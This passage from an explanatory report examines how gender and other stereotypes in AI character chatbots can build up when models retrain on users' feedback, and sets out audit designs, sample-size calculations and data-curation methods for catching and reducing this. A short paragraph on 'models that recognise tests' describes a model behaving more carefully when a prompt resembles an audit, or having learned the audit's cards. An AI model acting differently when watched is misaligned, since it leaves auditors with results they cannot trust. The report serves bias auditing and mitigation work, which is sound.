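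In policy areas that the training didn't cover, Qwen's copies still disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions, depending on the prompt. Mistral's political differences carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare, while the differences in GPT-OSS varied with the topic and the prompt.

A smaller version of Qwen tested what happens when models share feedback. With entirely separate audiences, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions. Replacing part of each audience's feedback with feedback from the general population steadily reduced this:

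| Share of pooled feedback | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each figure comes from a single run. The last one also roughly shows how much two copies differ by chance, since both learned from the same population in that run. By contrast, collecting feedback from 50 simulated users per question instead of 10 increased disagreement from 20.6% to 32.9%, although the users' opinions were no more extreme.

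Törnberg and colleagues then put the steps together in a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. Each model had a political position between −1 (left) and +1 (right), which changed after every round:

new position = old position + η × (audience's average − old position) − λ × old position

Here η is how strongly the model follows its audience, and λ is how strongly the company pulls it back to the centre. If a model's audience averages 0.32, which corresponds to a 90/10 split, and η is 0.05, the model settles at 0.27 when λ is 0.01 and at 0.16 when λ is 0.05. In the full simulation, users also moved between models, which changed each model's audience. Small initial differences grew, and the models nearly always kept their original order from left to right.

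Shuffling the feedback between models mostly stopped the differences from growing, so the cause was each model learning from its own users. With realistic values for users' choices and the models' response, differences grew in some scenarios and shrank in others, depending on how strongly users perceived the models' politics. The experiments didn't test whether real users would notice the differences that training produced and switch models because of them.

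The mechanism doesn't depend on politics, so it should apply to stereotypes too. If users of one character platform give a stereotype an advantage of 0.2, and users of another give it −0.2, the simple model predicts that after five rounds its share will go from 20% to 40% on the first platform and to 8% on the second. If the companies pooled equal amounts of feedback, the preferences would cancel out and both shares would stay at 20%. Pooling doesn't help if both audiences like the stereotype, because it gives each model the average preference.

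The size of the effect is much less likely to transfer. Each simulated user always chose an answer their party supported most over one it supported least. When the parties prefer opposite answers, a 90/10 audience therefore picks the majority's answer in about 90% of pairs. That is an advantage of 2.2, or 11 times the 0.2 in our example. The survey answers also stated opinions openly, while a stereotype may show only in who apologises across hundreds of stories. How far a stereotype would spread from mafia romances to other stories probably also depends on the model, as the carry-over to omitted topics did.

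A model trained on pooled feedback could also look balanced on average and still write more stereotyped replies for users who seem to want them. Törnberg and colleagues saw a similar effect in an exploratory test, where they trained models on balanced feedback that named each user's party. Mistral then gave the two parties different answers on 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%.

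### Whether people pick up a model's bias

In the simple model, people's cards don't change, and Taori and Hashimoto similarly assumed that the suggested tags don't affect which photographs people take. But users who absorb a stereotype from the characters they talk to may write it into new cards, which would change the data from humans as well.

Evidence from other settings suggests that people adopt an AI system's bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes hiring experiments in which participants worked with a system that favoured candidates of one race. When the bias was moderate, participants followed the system's preference almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious. Wei, Xie and colleagues cite writing experiments in which biased AI assistants shifted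 users' opinions and AI help made people's work more alike.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that this creates a feedback loop, because the biased decisions become data for the next model, but they don't measure it. The hiring participants were also following recommendations about real decisions, while someone who flirts with a cold billionaire persona knows that he is fictional. Knowing this could make users more resistant to bias, or less resistant because they aren't looking for it. They may also spend hundreds of hours with such characters, far longer than most experiments last.

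A direct test would randomly assign volunteers to chat for several weeks with either a more or a less stereotyped version of the same characters. Everyone would then write new cards for roles such as a boss, a nurse or an assistant, with no gender specified. If the group given the more stereotyped version wrote more commanding men and patient women than the other group, the users had picked up the pattern and passed it on. A second round of cards a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

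Anchor data would work much less well if the people writing them had absorbed even part of the model's stereotyping. In the earlier example, 20% of the anchor data were stereotyped in every round, and the model settled near 30%. Suppose instead that the company collects fresh anchor data from its own users each round, and that the stereotyped share of what they write has moved half as far from 20% as the model's has. The model then settles at about 43%. If the users' share moves as far as the model's, the anchor data no longer limit the model's stereotyping, and its share keeps rising towards 100%. Data are therefore not a reliable anchor just because humans wrote them, since the people who wrote them may have learned from the model.

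## Compare model versions and find the cause of a change

In the round-by-round model, a stereotype that users slightly prefer rises from 20% of replies to 23% after one retraining round. To check whether a real model changes like this, researchers have to give successive versions the same character cards and count the stereotyped replies. If the count rises, they still need to find the cause, because a company may change its base model, filters and training data in the same release.

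### Fix the test before the first update

The audit relies on a probe set, a fixed collection of cards and prompts given to every model version. For a character platform, the set should include users' own cards, sparse cards, counterfactual swaps and blank cards. Blank cards show whether a change has reached the default persona. They should be tested with many different opening messages, because 3,000 replies to "Hello" only show how the model responds to that greeting.

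The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the probe set, the model settings and the scoring rules in dated files, and don't edit them.
2. Freeze the judge. A judge that runs on a company's servers can change without notice, so a downloaded model is safer.
3. Run the old version again on the same day as the new one, with all the requests in random order.
4. Run one version twice, a few weeks apart, to see how much the results vary without an update.
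5. Choose the alarm level in advance, and decide what will happen if a version exceeds it.
6. Archive every reply, so that a better judge can rescore all the versions later.

Even the same model gives different results from run to run. Some companies let researchers fix the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, but OpenAI's API has no such setting for GPT-5.2. Tonneau and colleagues therefore ran each test condition five times to measure the variation.

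Longer conversations are also harder to compare, because two versions that answer the first message differently soon end up in different scenes. When Meta compared versions before its launch, annotators saw both models' replies at each turn, and the software picked one at random to continue the chat. Nie and colleagues explain that this kept the conversation history from favouring either model.

Setting the warning level after seeing the data makes it easy to excuse a bad result. Meta, for example, chose its 65% warning level for win rates only after version 12 had failed.

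### How many replies the audit needs

Suppose the audit should have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 23%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If every reply is independent, the number needed from each version is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77) ÷ (0.23 − 0.20)² ≈ 2,940

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. With this many replies, a measured rise of about 2.1 points is statistically significant, so that is a sensible alarm level. An alarm set at three points would miss a true three-point rise half the time.

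Replies to the same card aren't independent, because a card about a bossy father will tend to produce similar replies each time. If the researchers collect ten replies per card and the correlation within a card is 0.1, they must multiply the total by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

They then need about 5,580 replies from each version, or 558 cards with ten replies each. Collecting 50 replies per card would raise the total to about 17,300, so adding cards is much more efficient than adding replies per card.

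Giving both versions the same cards can reduce the number of replies needed, because differences between cards partly cancel out. At best, about 2,640 replies would be enough if the update affects every card equally. Nobody knows in advance whether it will, so 5,580 is the safer figure.

The calculation applies separately to each result the researchers want to report. To detect a three-point rise among blank cards alone, they need a sample of this size for the blank cards too.

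Testing more stereotypes also produces more false alarms. If a company tests 20 stereotypes that haven't changed, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one false alarm per update on average. It can use a stricter threshold for each test, or confirm every alarm with new replies before acting on it.

### What longitudinal audits have found

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) is the most careful recent example. In it, language models read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in name, gender and university. The audit ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

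GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models still available under the same name a year later. The prompts were identical to the last character, but the overall pattern of nine effects had changed (p = 0.005). Founders from elite universities received €16,950 more than others in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. A repeat after five weeks gave almost the same result as the second test, so ordinary variation is a less likely explanation for the change over the year.

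The audit also shows why clustering matters. GPT-4.1's preference for founders with French names over those with White American names disappeared within the year. The change is highly significant if every reply is treated as independent (p < 0.001). But the audit used only six French names, and when Facchini corrected for this, the p-value was 0.13. None of the nine effects changed significantly by this stricter standard, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern rather than in any single effect.

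DeepSeek's newer model shows that a bias can change form between versions. Among founders who received money, the advantage of an elite degree fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. But the gap between founders with and without elite degrees in how often they received any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor who looked only at investment size would have reported an improvement. In character chats, a new version might similarly write fewer submissive women but more stories in which women have no job.

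Three other audits compared successive generations of models. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) had 12 models invent 10,000 people each, then measured how strongly traits such as gender were associated with traits such as occupation. It used Cramér's V, which is 0 if gender provides no information about a person's job and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. The scores below are rescaled so that anything above 1 is "very high".

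| Model | Average of 16 associations | Gender and occupation | Gender and social class | Ethnicity and occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.40 | 1.37 |

The average fell for two generations and then rose above its starting point. The average can be misleading, because the link between gender and occupation grew stronger from GPT-4 to GPT-4o while the average fell.

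A higher Cramér's V doesn't always mean more stereotyping, because it rises with any association, including one that contradicts a stereotype. GPT-5 gave IT jobs to 22% of its lesbian characters, compared with an average of about 4% for the earlier GPT models, but Cramér's V doesn't show whether this association is a stereotype. The prompt also asked for "diverse" profiles, so the results may partly reflect how each model responds to that word.

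Image generators have also changed unevenly. Gupta and Brown (*Newer Is Not Fairer*, 2026) gave four generations of Stable Diffusion the same prompts for 20 occupations, with the same random seeds. Men appeared in 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1% of the pictures, from the oldest model to the newest. The newest model improved on most jobs that women usually hold, but 98% of its pilots were men, compared with 80–88% in the earlier models. Software classified the gender of the people pictured, and its labels matched a human reviewer's on 48 of 50 images.

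*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) reports that explicit bias declined from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, but implicit bias in simulated agents' decisions persisted or even grew. A probe set that only asks characters for their views on women could therefore miss bias in how those characters assign work.

A finding of no bias also applies only to the task tested. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports no measurable disparity when open models assessed patients' pain, but notes that the same model families show bias in other tasks, such as recruitment.

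None of these audits traced a change to user data. They show that a stereotype can grow, shrink or change form between versions, so researchers need a way to separate the possible causes.

### Cross the models with the cards

Imagine that the share of stereotyped replies on a platform rises from 20% to 29% in a year. The company has updated its model, but users have also written new cards. To separate the two causes, researchers run both models on both sets of cards:

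| | Old cards | New cards | Effect of the new cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 23% | +3 points |
| New model | 24% | 29% | +5 points |
| Effect of the new model | +4 points | +6 points | |

On the old cards, the new model adds 4 points. With the old model, the new cards add 3 points. If the two effects simply added up, the new model would give stereotyped replies to 27% of prompts from the new cards. The actual figure is 29%, and the extra 2 points are the interaction:

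29 − 24 − 23 + 20 = 2

The interaction means that switching to the new model increases stereotyping more on the new cards than on the old ones. Authors may have learned to write cards that bring out the new model's tendencies. Or the new cards may include more mafia romances, and the model may have changed most in that genre. Comparing the models on mafia romances alone would help distinguish these explanations.

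An interaction is harder to detect than a difference between two versions because it includes the random error in all four figures. With 2,940 independent replies in each cell, the margin of error is about ±3.1 points, so a two-point interaction could easily be due to chance. Detecting an interaction that small 80% of the time would take about 14,200 replies per cell.

The old and new cards should be random samples from their periods, weighted by use in the same way. Otherwise, the effect of a new front page could be mistaken for a change in what people write.

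Researchers also need access to the old model. Of Facchini's four original models, two were shut down within a year, and a third was no longer available through the same service. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.1 in January 2027, giving three months' notice although its stated policy is six. Anyone who plans a crossed comparison should collect new cards and run the old model on them as soon as the company announces that model's retirement.

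Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a similar design to study how training affects bias. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They ran each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, including stereotyping.

Models built on the same base model had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared fine-tuning data. If this also holds for stereotypes in role-play, a new base model could change them more than a year of user feedback. A company that replaces its base model and its user data in the same release won't know which one caused a change in stereotypes unless it trains both the old and new base models on each set of user data.

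The crossed comparison can attribute 4 points to the new model, but it can't show why the model changed. The card effect could still reflect feedback, because people may have written more stereotyped cards after months of using the old model.

### Train the same model with and without user data

Only a training experiment can show that user data caused the change in the model. Engineers train two models from the same base, with the same settings and data, except that only one is also trained on user data. If that model gives more stereotyped replies to the same probe set, the user data caused the difference.

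Comparing released versions can't establish that training on data from user-made personas caused more stereotyped replies, even if both increased together over many updates. The company might also have reduced its safety examples or given engagement more weight in each update.

Simply leaving the user data out would give one model fewer examples and probably much less romance. A better experiment has three groups of models:

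- The first trains on users' conversations and their reactions.
- The second trains on the same conversations, but the engineers shuffle the reactions among the replies, so the reactions no longer reveal what users liked.
- The third trains on the same amount of conversation from paid writers, matched for genre.

The difference between the first two groups is the effect of users' reactions, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the conversations' content. A company that finds an effect of reactions should look at its reward model, while an effect of content suggests a problem with the sample of chats.

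Each group needs several models, because training involves chance. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten small models that differed only in their random seeds. Their overall scores on one stereotype test varied by 3.94 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44.

The number of models needed per group is roughly

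2 × 7.84 × (standard deviation between models)² ÷ (difference to detect)²

The overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, so three models per group would be just enough to detect a three-point difference. The physical appearance scores had a range of 19.44 points among ten models, which suggests a standard deviation of about 6. Detecting a three-point difference in those scores would take more than 60 models per group, which no company is likely to train.

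Better tests may reduce that number. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced these ten models, suggests that much of the variation in bias scores comes from unreliable tests, such as those with too few items. Results may also vary less between models fine-tuned from a shared base than between models trained from scratch. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on two datasets, with three seeds each. The average shift in a measure of internal bias differed by 0.38 between the datasets, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.024.

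Yahia and colleagues also examined the effect of leaving out one source of pretraining data. On two tests, removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral but moved race scores in opposite directions. A model trained on a mixture with 75% of one collection scored higher for stereotyping than models trained on either collection alone, so an experiment that removes all user data won't necessarily predict the effect of removing half. The team compared only one model per mixture, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

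Two studies give reason to expect a modest effect. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes appeared early in pretraining and that later training changed the overall scores little. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Mistral began with very different covert biases about dialect, and that further training on people's preferences had relatively little effect on either. But neither study trained models on engagement from a character platform, and a model's score on a sentence test could stay the same even if the girlfriend characters it writes become more submissive.

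One round of this experiment would show that user data changed the model. A feedback loop also requires the changed model to influence the next round of data. To test this, the company would give each model to a separate, randomly chosen group of users. It would then retrain the first model on its group's chats and the other on new conversations from paid writers, and repeat the process. If the gap between the models grows over several rounds, the loop is amplifying the stereotype. If the gap appears and then stays the same, user data have an effect, but it doesn't build up.

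New cards should be visible only within the group that wrote them, so that the groups don't influence each other.

Much of the testing infrastructure already exists. Nie and colleagues report that Meta typically gave each side of a test 10% of its traffic, though for only a week. The obstacle for outsiders is access. In *AI Companions*, a report from a Stanford workshop, Linthicum (2026) notes that developers have the real-world data that researchers need, while academics offer more independence. The report calls for partnerships between them. In such a partnership, the company could train the models while outside researchers kept the probe set and chose the alarm level.

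Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that "fairness interventions remain guesswork" unless researchers trace bias through the whole pipeline. They say researchers rarely do this and usually measure bias after training instead.

### Find stereotypes that nobody listed

A scoring sheet covers only the stereotypes its designers thought of. A new model might write female managers who ask permission before giving an opinion, and an audit that scores only apologies and childcare wouldn't detect it.

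One way to search for such changes is to compare the wording for each group across versions. Researchers calculate the weighted log-odds of each word for female and male characters, once for the old model and once for the new. The change in a word's association with women is then

z = (δ new − δ old) ÷ √(standard error new² + standard error old²)

Suppose "sorry" has a δ of 0.2 in the old version and 0.6 in the new one, each with a standard error of 0.1. The difference has a z-score of about 2.8, so the word deserves a closer look. But comparing 5,000 unchanged words would produce about 250 differences that are significant at the 5% level by chance, so this list is only a source of ideas.

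Some stereotypes don't depend on particular words. For example, a manager can ask permission to speak with "Would it be all right if I said something?" or "Can I just add one thing?" Software can cluster replies by meaning, and researchers can look for clusters that have grown between versions for one gender but not the other. People then read a sample from each cluster, without knowing which version produced the replies, and write a definition of what the replies have in common.

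Finally, researchers apply the definition to replies from cards they didn't use in the search. If the share of female managers who ask permission appears to have risen from 2% to 5%, confirming the rise takes about 585 new, independent replies per version. Researchers also need to run the same test on male managers, because the new model may make all managers more polite.

Language models can do part of this work. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of a model the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each topic, another model read about 20 pairs of replies and described how the versions differed. A judge then used the description to rate how well each new reply matched one version or the other, without being told which version had written it. The team kept a description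 only if it helped the judge tell the versions apart.

When the researchers secretly gave one version a personality trait, the method found the trait in every run, though only about 65% of the topics revealed it. The method also found side effects after engineers edited ten facts in a Llama model, including one about Tirana, Albania's capital. The edited model kept turning unrelated subjects into stories about politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. A conventional personality test based only on "yes" and "no" answers showed almost no change.

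The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. In a model that developers had trained to forget Harry Potter, Pope and colleagues confirmed none of 135 proposed differences with prompts about personality, but about 10 of 50 with prompts about people and other topics from Wikipedia. An audit of a character platform therefore needs prompts from the platform's own genres. The method costs only about nine cents per proposed difference, but it can miss rare behaviour. It also compares whole model versions, so researchers would have to adapt it to find changes that affect only one group.

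*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find which features of an application affect a model's decision. A language model read 30 applications and suggested features that might matter. The software then created pairs of applications that differed in one feature and tested them on up to 2,500 cases. It rediscovered gender and race biases and found others that earlier manual studies hadn't covered. In a hiring task, for example, one model's acceptance rate was 4 percentage points higher when applicants' CVs showed better Spanish. The same approach could vary a character's accent, age or job without anyone choosing those features in advance.

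The team checked the results several times as data came in, which normally raises the risk of a false alarm. It avoided this by requiring much stronger evidence early. For a single test at the 5% level, its rule requires a p-value below about 0.0001 with a quarter of the data in, and below 0.006 at the halfway point. A company could use the same rule to stop an update early if stereotyping rises sharply.

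These methods can't show that nothing else has changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) warns that the methods evaluate only the differences they find, and that people still need to check the important differences.

### Audit a platform from outside

Researchers without a company's help can use scripted accounts, which follow a fixed plan instead of behaving like a particular person. On a character platform, 20 new accounts could open the same characters each month and send the same three messages, whatever the characters reply. Half the accounts could present the user as a woman and half as a man. With volunteers, researchers can't create histories that differ in only one detail, a limitation that *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) also describes.

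The accounts must look consistent to the platform. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) matched each account's language, time zone and internet connection to the United States. Researchers often conceal that such accounts are fake so that the platform treats them normally. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses the legal risk this creates. Accounts that talk only to chatbots don't deceive other users, but their messages still add to the characters' popularity and may enter the training data.

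It is often easier to build and test a copy of the chatbot. But *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that the copy may behave quite differently if researchers don't know the original's underlying model, hidden instructions or filters.

Researchers should save every reply immediately, with the card, the date and any version number. Data-access law may let them request some records later, but by then users or moderators may have deleted the material. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes this problem on TikTok and Instagram, where researchers compared what scripted accounts had seen with what the platforms' research tools returned months later.

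An outsider may not know when a model changes. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini reports that Google disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's replies, and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Even the same model can behave differently if the company alters the systems around it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of bias in a supposedly fixed model halved between June and August, while a related component stayed the same.

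Frequent small tests help date such changes. With 100 independent replies a day, the margin of error around a 20% share is about 8 percentage points for one day and 1.4 for a 30-day month. A monthly average can show that something changed, and the daily results can narrow down when it happened if the change was large.

**Changed filters.** A platform may also start to block some replies before users see them. Suppose a model gives 200 stereotyped replies out of 1,000, and a new filter blocks 60 of these and 20 others. The visible share falls from 20% to 140 ÷ 920, or about 15%, though the model hasn't changed. Users see fewer stereotypes, but the model may still produce them in another product without the filter. Researchers should therefore report how many replies the platform blocked and not treat missing replies as harmless.

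**Models that recognise tests.** A model may behave more carefully when a prompt resembles a test. It may also have been trained on the test, since a platform that trains on chats can include an auditor's chats. Probes should therefore look like ordinary conversations, and researchers should keep some cards in reserve. If the new version does well on the familiar cards but not on the reserve cards, it has probably learned the test. On a platform that trains on chats, each reserve card is safe to use only once.

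**Judges that share the bias.** A judge trained on much the same text as the chatbot may consider a patient, self-sacrificing wife normal and fail to flag her. If it misses the same proportion in every version, researchers can still detect a change, although they will underestimate the total. The greater danger is that the new version expresses the stereotype more subtly. Suppose the true share rises from 20% to 24%, but the judge catches 90% of stereotyped replies from the old version and only 75% from the new one. It will report 18% for both:

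0.20 × 0.90 = 0.24 × 0.75 = 0.18

Freezing the judge doesn't prevent this error, because its accuracy can change when the replies change. People need to label a fresh random sample from every version, including replies the judge marked harmless. If the judge's error rates have changed, researchers can correct the totals or rescore the archived replies with a better judge.

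## Curate the training data

Once a company has traced a stereotype to its user data, it can change the data used to train the next model. It has to decide which conversations to exclude, how to sample and label the rest, what other data to add, and what to record about each example.

### Exclude

Removing conversations limits what passes from the platform's logs into the training set. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a recent case in which ChatGPT, from GPT-5.1 onwards, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in its metaphors. The company traced much of the habit to its training for "Nerdy", a persona that users could pick from a menu. It retired the persona, dropped the reward signal responsible and removed training examples that contained creature words.

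Even this filter needed judgement, because mentioning raccoons and pigeons turned out to be part of the habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The filter also came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause.

A stereotype is harder to filter because no list of words would catch the annoyed billionaire and his late assistant. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, tried a simple rule. They had a small Google model, Gemma-2-2b-it, write new instructions based on prompts such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", then write more from its own output, for three generations. Their filter removed text that too often paired a job with the stereotypical pronoun. Finally, they trained a classifier to predict gender from the text and scored the gap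 between its probabilities for "male" and "female":

| Method | Low starting bias | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Filtering | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| Extra neutral examples | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 |

Filtering nearly halved the score in one case, doubled it in another and made no difference in the third. Kattamuri and colleagues suggest that the filter also removed valid examples and reduced variety. The measure is doubtful, since the untreated text scored best when the starting prompts were most biased. The team never retrained the model, so the experiment provides little evidence of what a filter does over several retraining rounds.

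### Sample by trope and by user

Sampling decides how much weight each remaining conversation gets. Meta's limit of 3% per character prevents one billionaire from dominating, but a cap per character isn't a cap per trope. Twenty cold billionaires with different names could each supply 2.5% of the conversations. All of them would pass, and together they would fill half the training data:

20 × 2.5% = 50%

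Removing near-duplicates would help only if the scenes were very similar. One billionaire might meet his assistant in an office, another on a yacht and a third at his brother's wedding.

To cap the trope, engineers first have to label it in each conversation, using written definitions like those researchers apply to character cards. Suppose 50,000 of 100,000 conversations contain the trope and the company wants to reduce that share to 20%. It can keep 12,500 of those conversations and discard the other 37,500. Or it can keep all the data and give each trope conversation a weight of 0.4 and every other conversation a weight of 1.6, but this also amplifies any stereotypes in the other conversations.

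The cap is only as good as the labels. If the software misses 30% of the trope conversations, 15,000 of them count as ordinary ones. The company then keeps 16,250 labelled conversations to reach its 20%, but the true share is

(16,250 + 15,000) ÷ (16,250 + 65,000) ≈ 38%

Sampling by user changes whose reactions the reward model learns from. In the earlier example, a tenth of users supplied 60% of the preference pairs, and a small majority of the pairs favored the stereotyped reply. Giving every user equal weight turns that majority into a minority, so training would push against the stereotype.

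The price is a noisier estimate. The usual formula for the number of equally weighted pairs that would carry the same information is

effective number = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

In this example, 10,000 pairs become equivalent to about 4,900. Weighting users equally requires no demographic data, whereas balancing by gender or ethnicity means asking users for sensitive information or guessing it.

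A related option is to pool feedback across audiences, which kept the models closer together in the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues. But pooling also averages away the legitimate tastes of smaller audiences. If a queer romance platform pooled its ratings with those of a much larger platform, the resulting model would mostly reflect what straight users like.

There is little evidence on whether resampling works over repeated retraining. Stoecker and colleagues reviewed 24 studies, nearly all on recommenders. Only two of the studies changed the data before training, while 17 changed the learning method. The review also cites simulations in which remedies for bias worked at first but failed later.

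### Label the unwanted trait

Labels change what a model learns from an example. *Inoculation prompting*, a recent technique, trains the model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

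They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so training is less likely to change the model's general behaviour. The instruction's wording matters. In a test with insecure code, an instruction that described the unwanted behaviour worked, but a similar one that didn't mention it failed.

A character card may already work like such an instruction. If the card specifies a cold, controlling boyfriend, it explains his coldness in the chat. A card that reads only "Billionaire CEO" doesn't explain why his assistant is a devoted woman, so the model may learn that pairing as a general rule. This suggests that the stereotypes that most need a label are the ones the card's author didn't request, but nobody has tested this on character chats.

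Most such chats mix good material, such as lively dialogue, with an unwanted stereotype, so deleting a chat loses both. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied this problem with data in which 5% of examples were clean, showing only the wanted trait, and 95% showed both wanted and unwanted traits. They repeated the clean examples to make up 25% of training and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. They added a request for the unwanted trait to the mixed examples.

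In all six tests, this method reduced the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts more than labelling every example did. On average, the model also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the 5% worked about as well as using 25% or 50% distinct clean examples without repetition. This is encouraging for a platform that can check only a small part of its data.

The unwanted trait spread considerably more when mixed examples slipped into the clean group, but giving clean examples the unwanted label made little difference. A company that is unsure about a conversation can therefore label it as stereotyped and still use it, whereas a cautious filter would delete it.

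The six tests covered traits such as flattery, capital letters and harmful financial advice, not stereotypes about social groups. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also notes that the technique gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning, and that sentences resembling the training instruction can bring the trait back even when they mean the opposite. This is a particular risk on a character platform, where a user's card could easily resemble that instruction. Anthropic has nevertheless used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to the same paper.

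### Correct the reward model

If users' ratings favour a stereotype, engineers can correct the preference pairs. Suppose the stereotyped reply wins 550 of 1,000 matched pairs. Adding 100 pairs in which the other reply wins brings its share to 550 of 1,100, or 50%. They can also subtract a penalty from the score:

corrected score = original score − *b* × amount of unrequested stereotyping

With a 55% win rate, *b* is again 0.2. The penalty applies only to unrequested cold men because penalizing all cold men would teach the chatbot to ignore cards that ask for one.

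OpenAI found its faulty reward by comparing replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score replies with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. OpenAI could remove that reward because it served one persona. The main reward for a whole character platform would be harder to remove, so correcting it is more realistic.

A correction also has to preserve the character's other traits. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that written examples can enforce two properties at once, which ranking one reply above another can't do. A fair portrayal of a doctor might combine competence and compassion. If the reward model only penalises patience in female characters, the next version may write brusque women. Examples of women who are both patient and ambitious would show the model what to write instead.

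Engineers have to curate the prompts as well as correct the reward model. Otherwise, the chatbot will still copy stereotypes from earlier turns of a conversation, as Meta's chatbot did with emoji.

### Mix in other data

Anchor data weaken the link between one model's output and the next model's training. They stopped the stereotype from taking over in the round-by-round calculation. But they cost money to collect, and they need checking even if people wrote every word.

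For example, Proskurina and colleagues trained their model on human-written biographies before any training on synthetic text, and its gender bias score rose from 10.3 to 13.2. They had included the same number of biographies per profession, but that doesn't balance women and men within each profession. Anchor data for character chats should balance the association itself, such as how often women and men hold power, as well as the number of women and men.

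Gender-swapped copies are one way to do this. Suppose 30% of 1,000 male characters are commanding and 10% of 1,000 female characters are. If engineers copy every conversation with the genders reversed, each group has 2,000 characters, of whom 400 are commanding:

(300 + 100) ÷ 2,000 = 20%

The gap disappears, but the proportion of commanding characters stays the same. The main advantage over filtering is that the villains stay in the data.

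Adding gender-swapped copies gave by far the lowest scores in the table above. Kattamuri and colleagues report a 91% reduction, calculated from the average scores. Averaging the three separate reductions instead gives about 75%, and the reduction with the most biased prompts was only 32%. Adding equal numbers of male and female examples may lower this score almost automatically. A second measure, based on embeddings, showed more bias with the copies than without them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

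Swapping genders in a whole conversation is harder than in one instruction. The software has to change the user's messages as well as the character's, and keep references such as "my husband" consistent over hundreds of turns. Reversing one partner's gender turns a gay romance into a straight one, while reversing both keeps the couple gay. A story about coming out as transgender may make no sense after a swap, so it can go into training without a swapped copy.

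### Record where each example came from

A provenance tag is a record attached to a training example. For a character chat, it should identify:

- the card, the character and the model version that wrote the reply
- the trope labels, and the version of the software that assigned them
- the user's consent and the privacy policy in force
- every training run that used the example.

Tags alone don't change what the model learns, but they let the company correct a mistake in the next round of training. If version 12 turns out to have written submissive assistants, engineers can find all of its replies and remove them from later training sets. They can also train models with and without those replies to check whether the replies caused the problem. If the company keeps tags for excluded conversations too, it can check whether a filter removes some groups' chats more often than others'.

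Removing data doesn't repair a model that has already learned from it. Biderman and colleagues explain that attempts to make a model forget memorised text often make it worse overall, because the model reproduces that text partly through the same mechanisms it uses for all language. A stereotype could be even harder to forget, since it comes from thousands of conversations rather than one passage. The reliable remedy is to retrain from a version saved before the model was trained on the data, which is expensive.

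They also caution that tracing a behaviour to its data can mean two things. One method estimates what would happen if engineers reshuffled the data and trained again. Another estimates how much each example influenced a particular finished model. The results can differ because later training data have more influence. The tag should therefore record both whether and when the model trained on an example.

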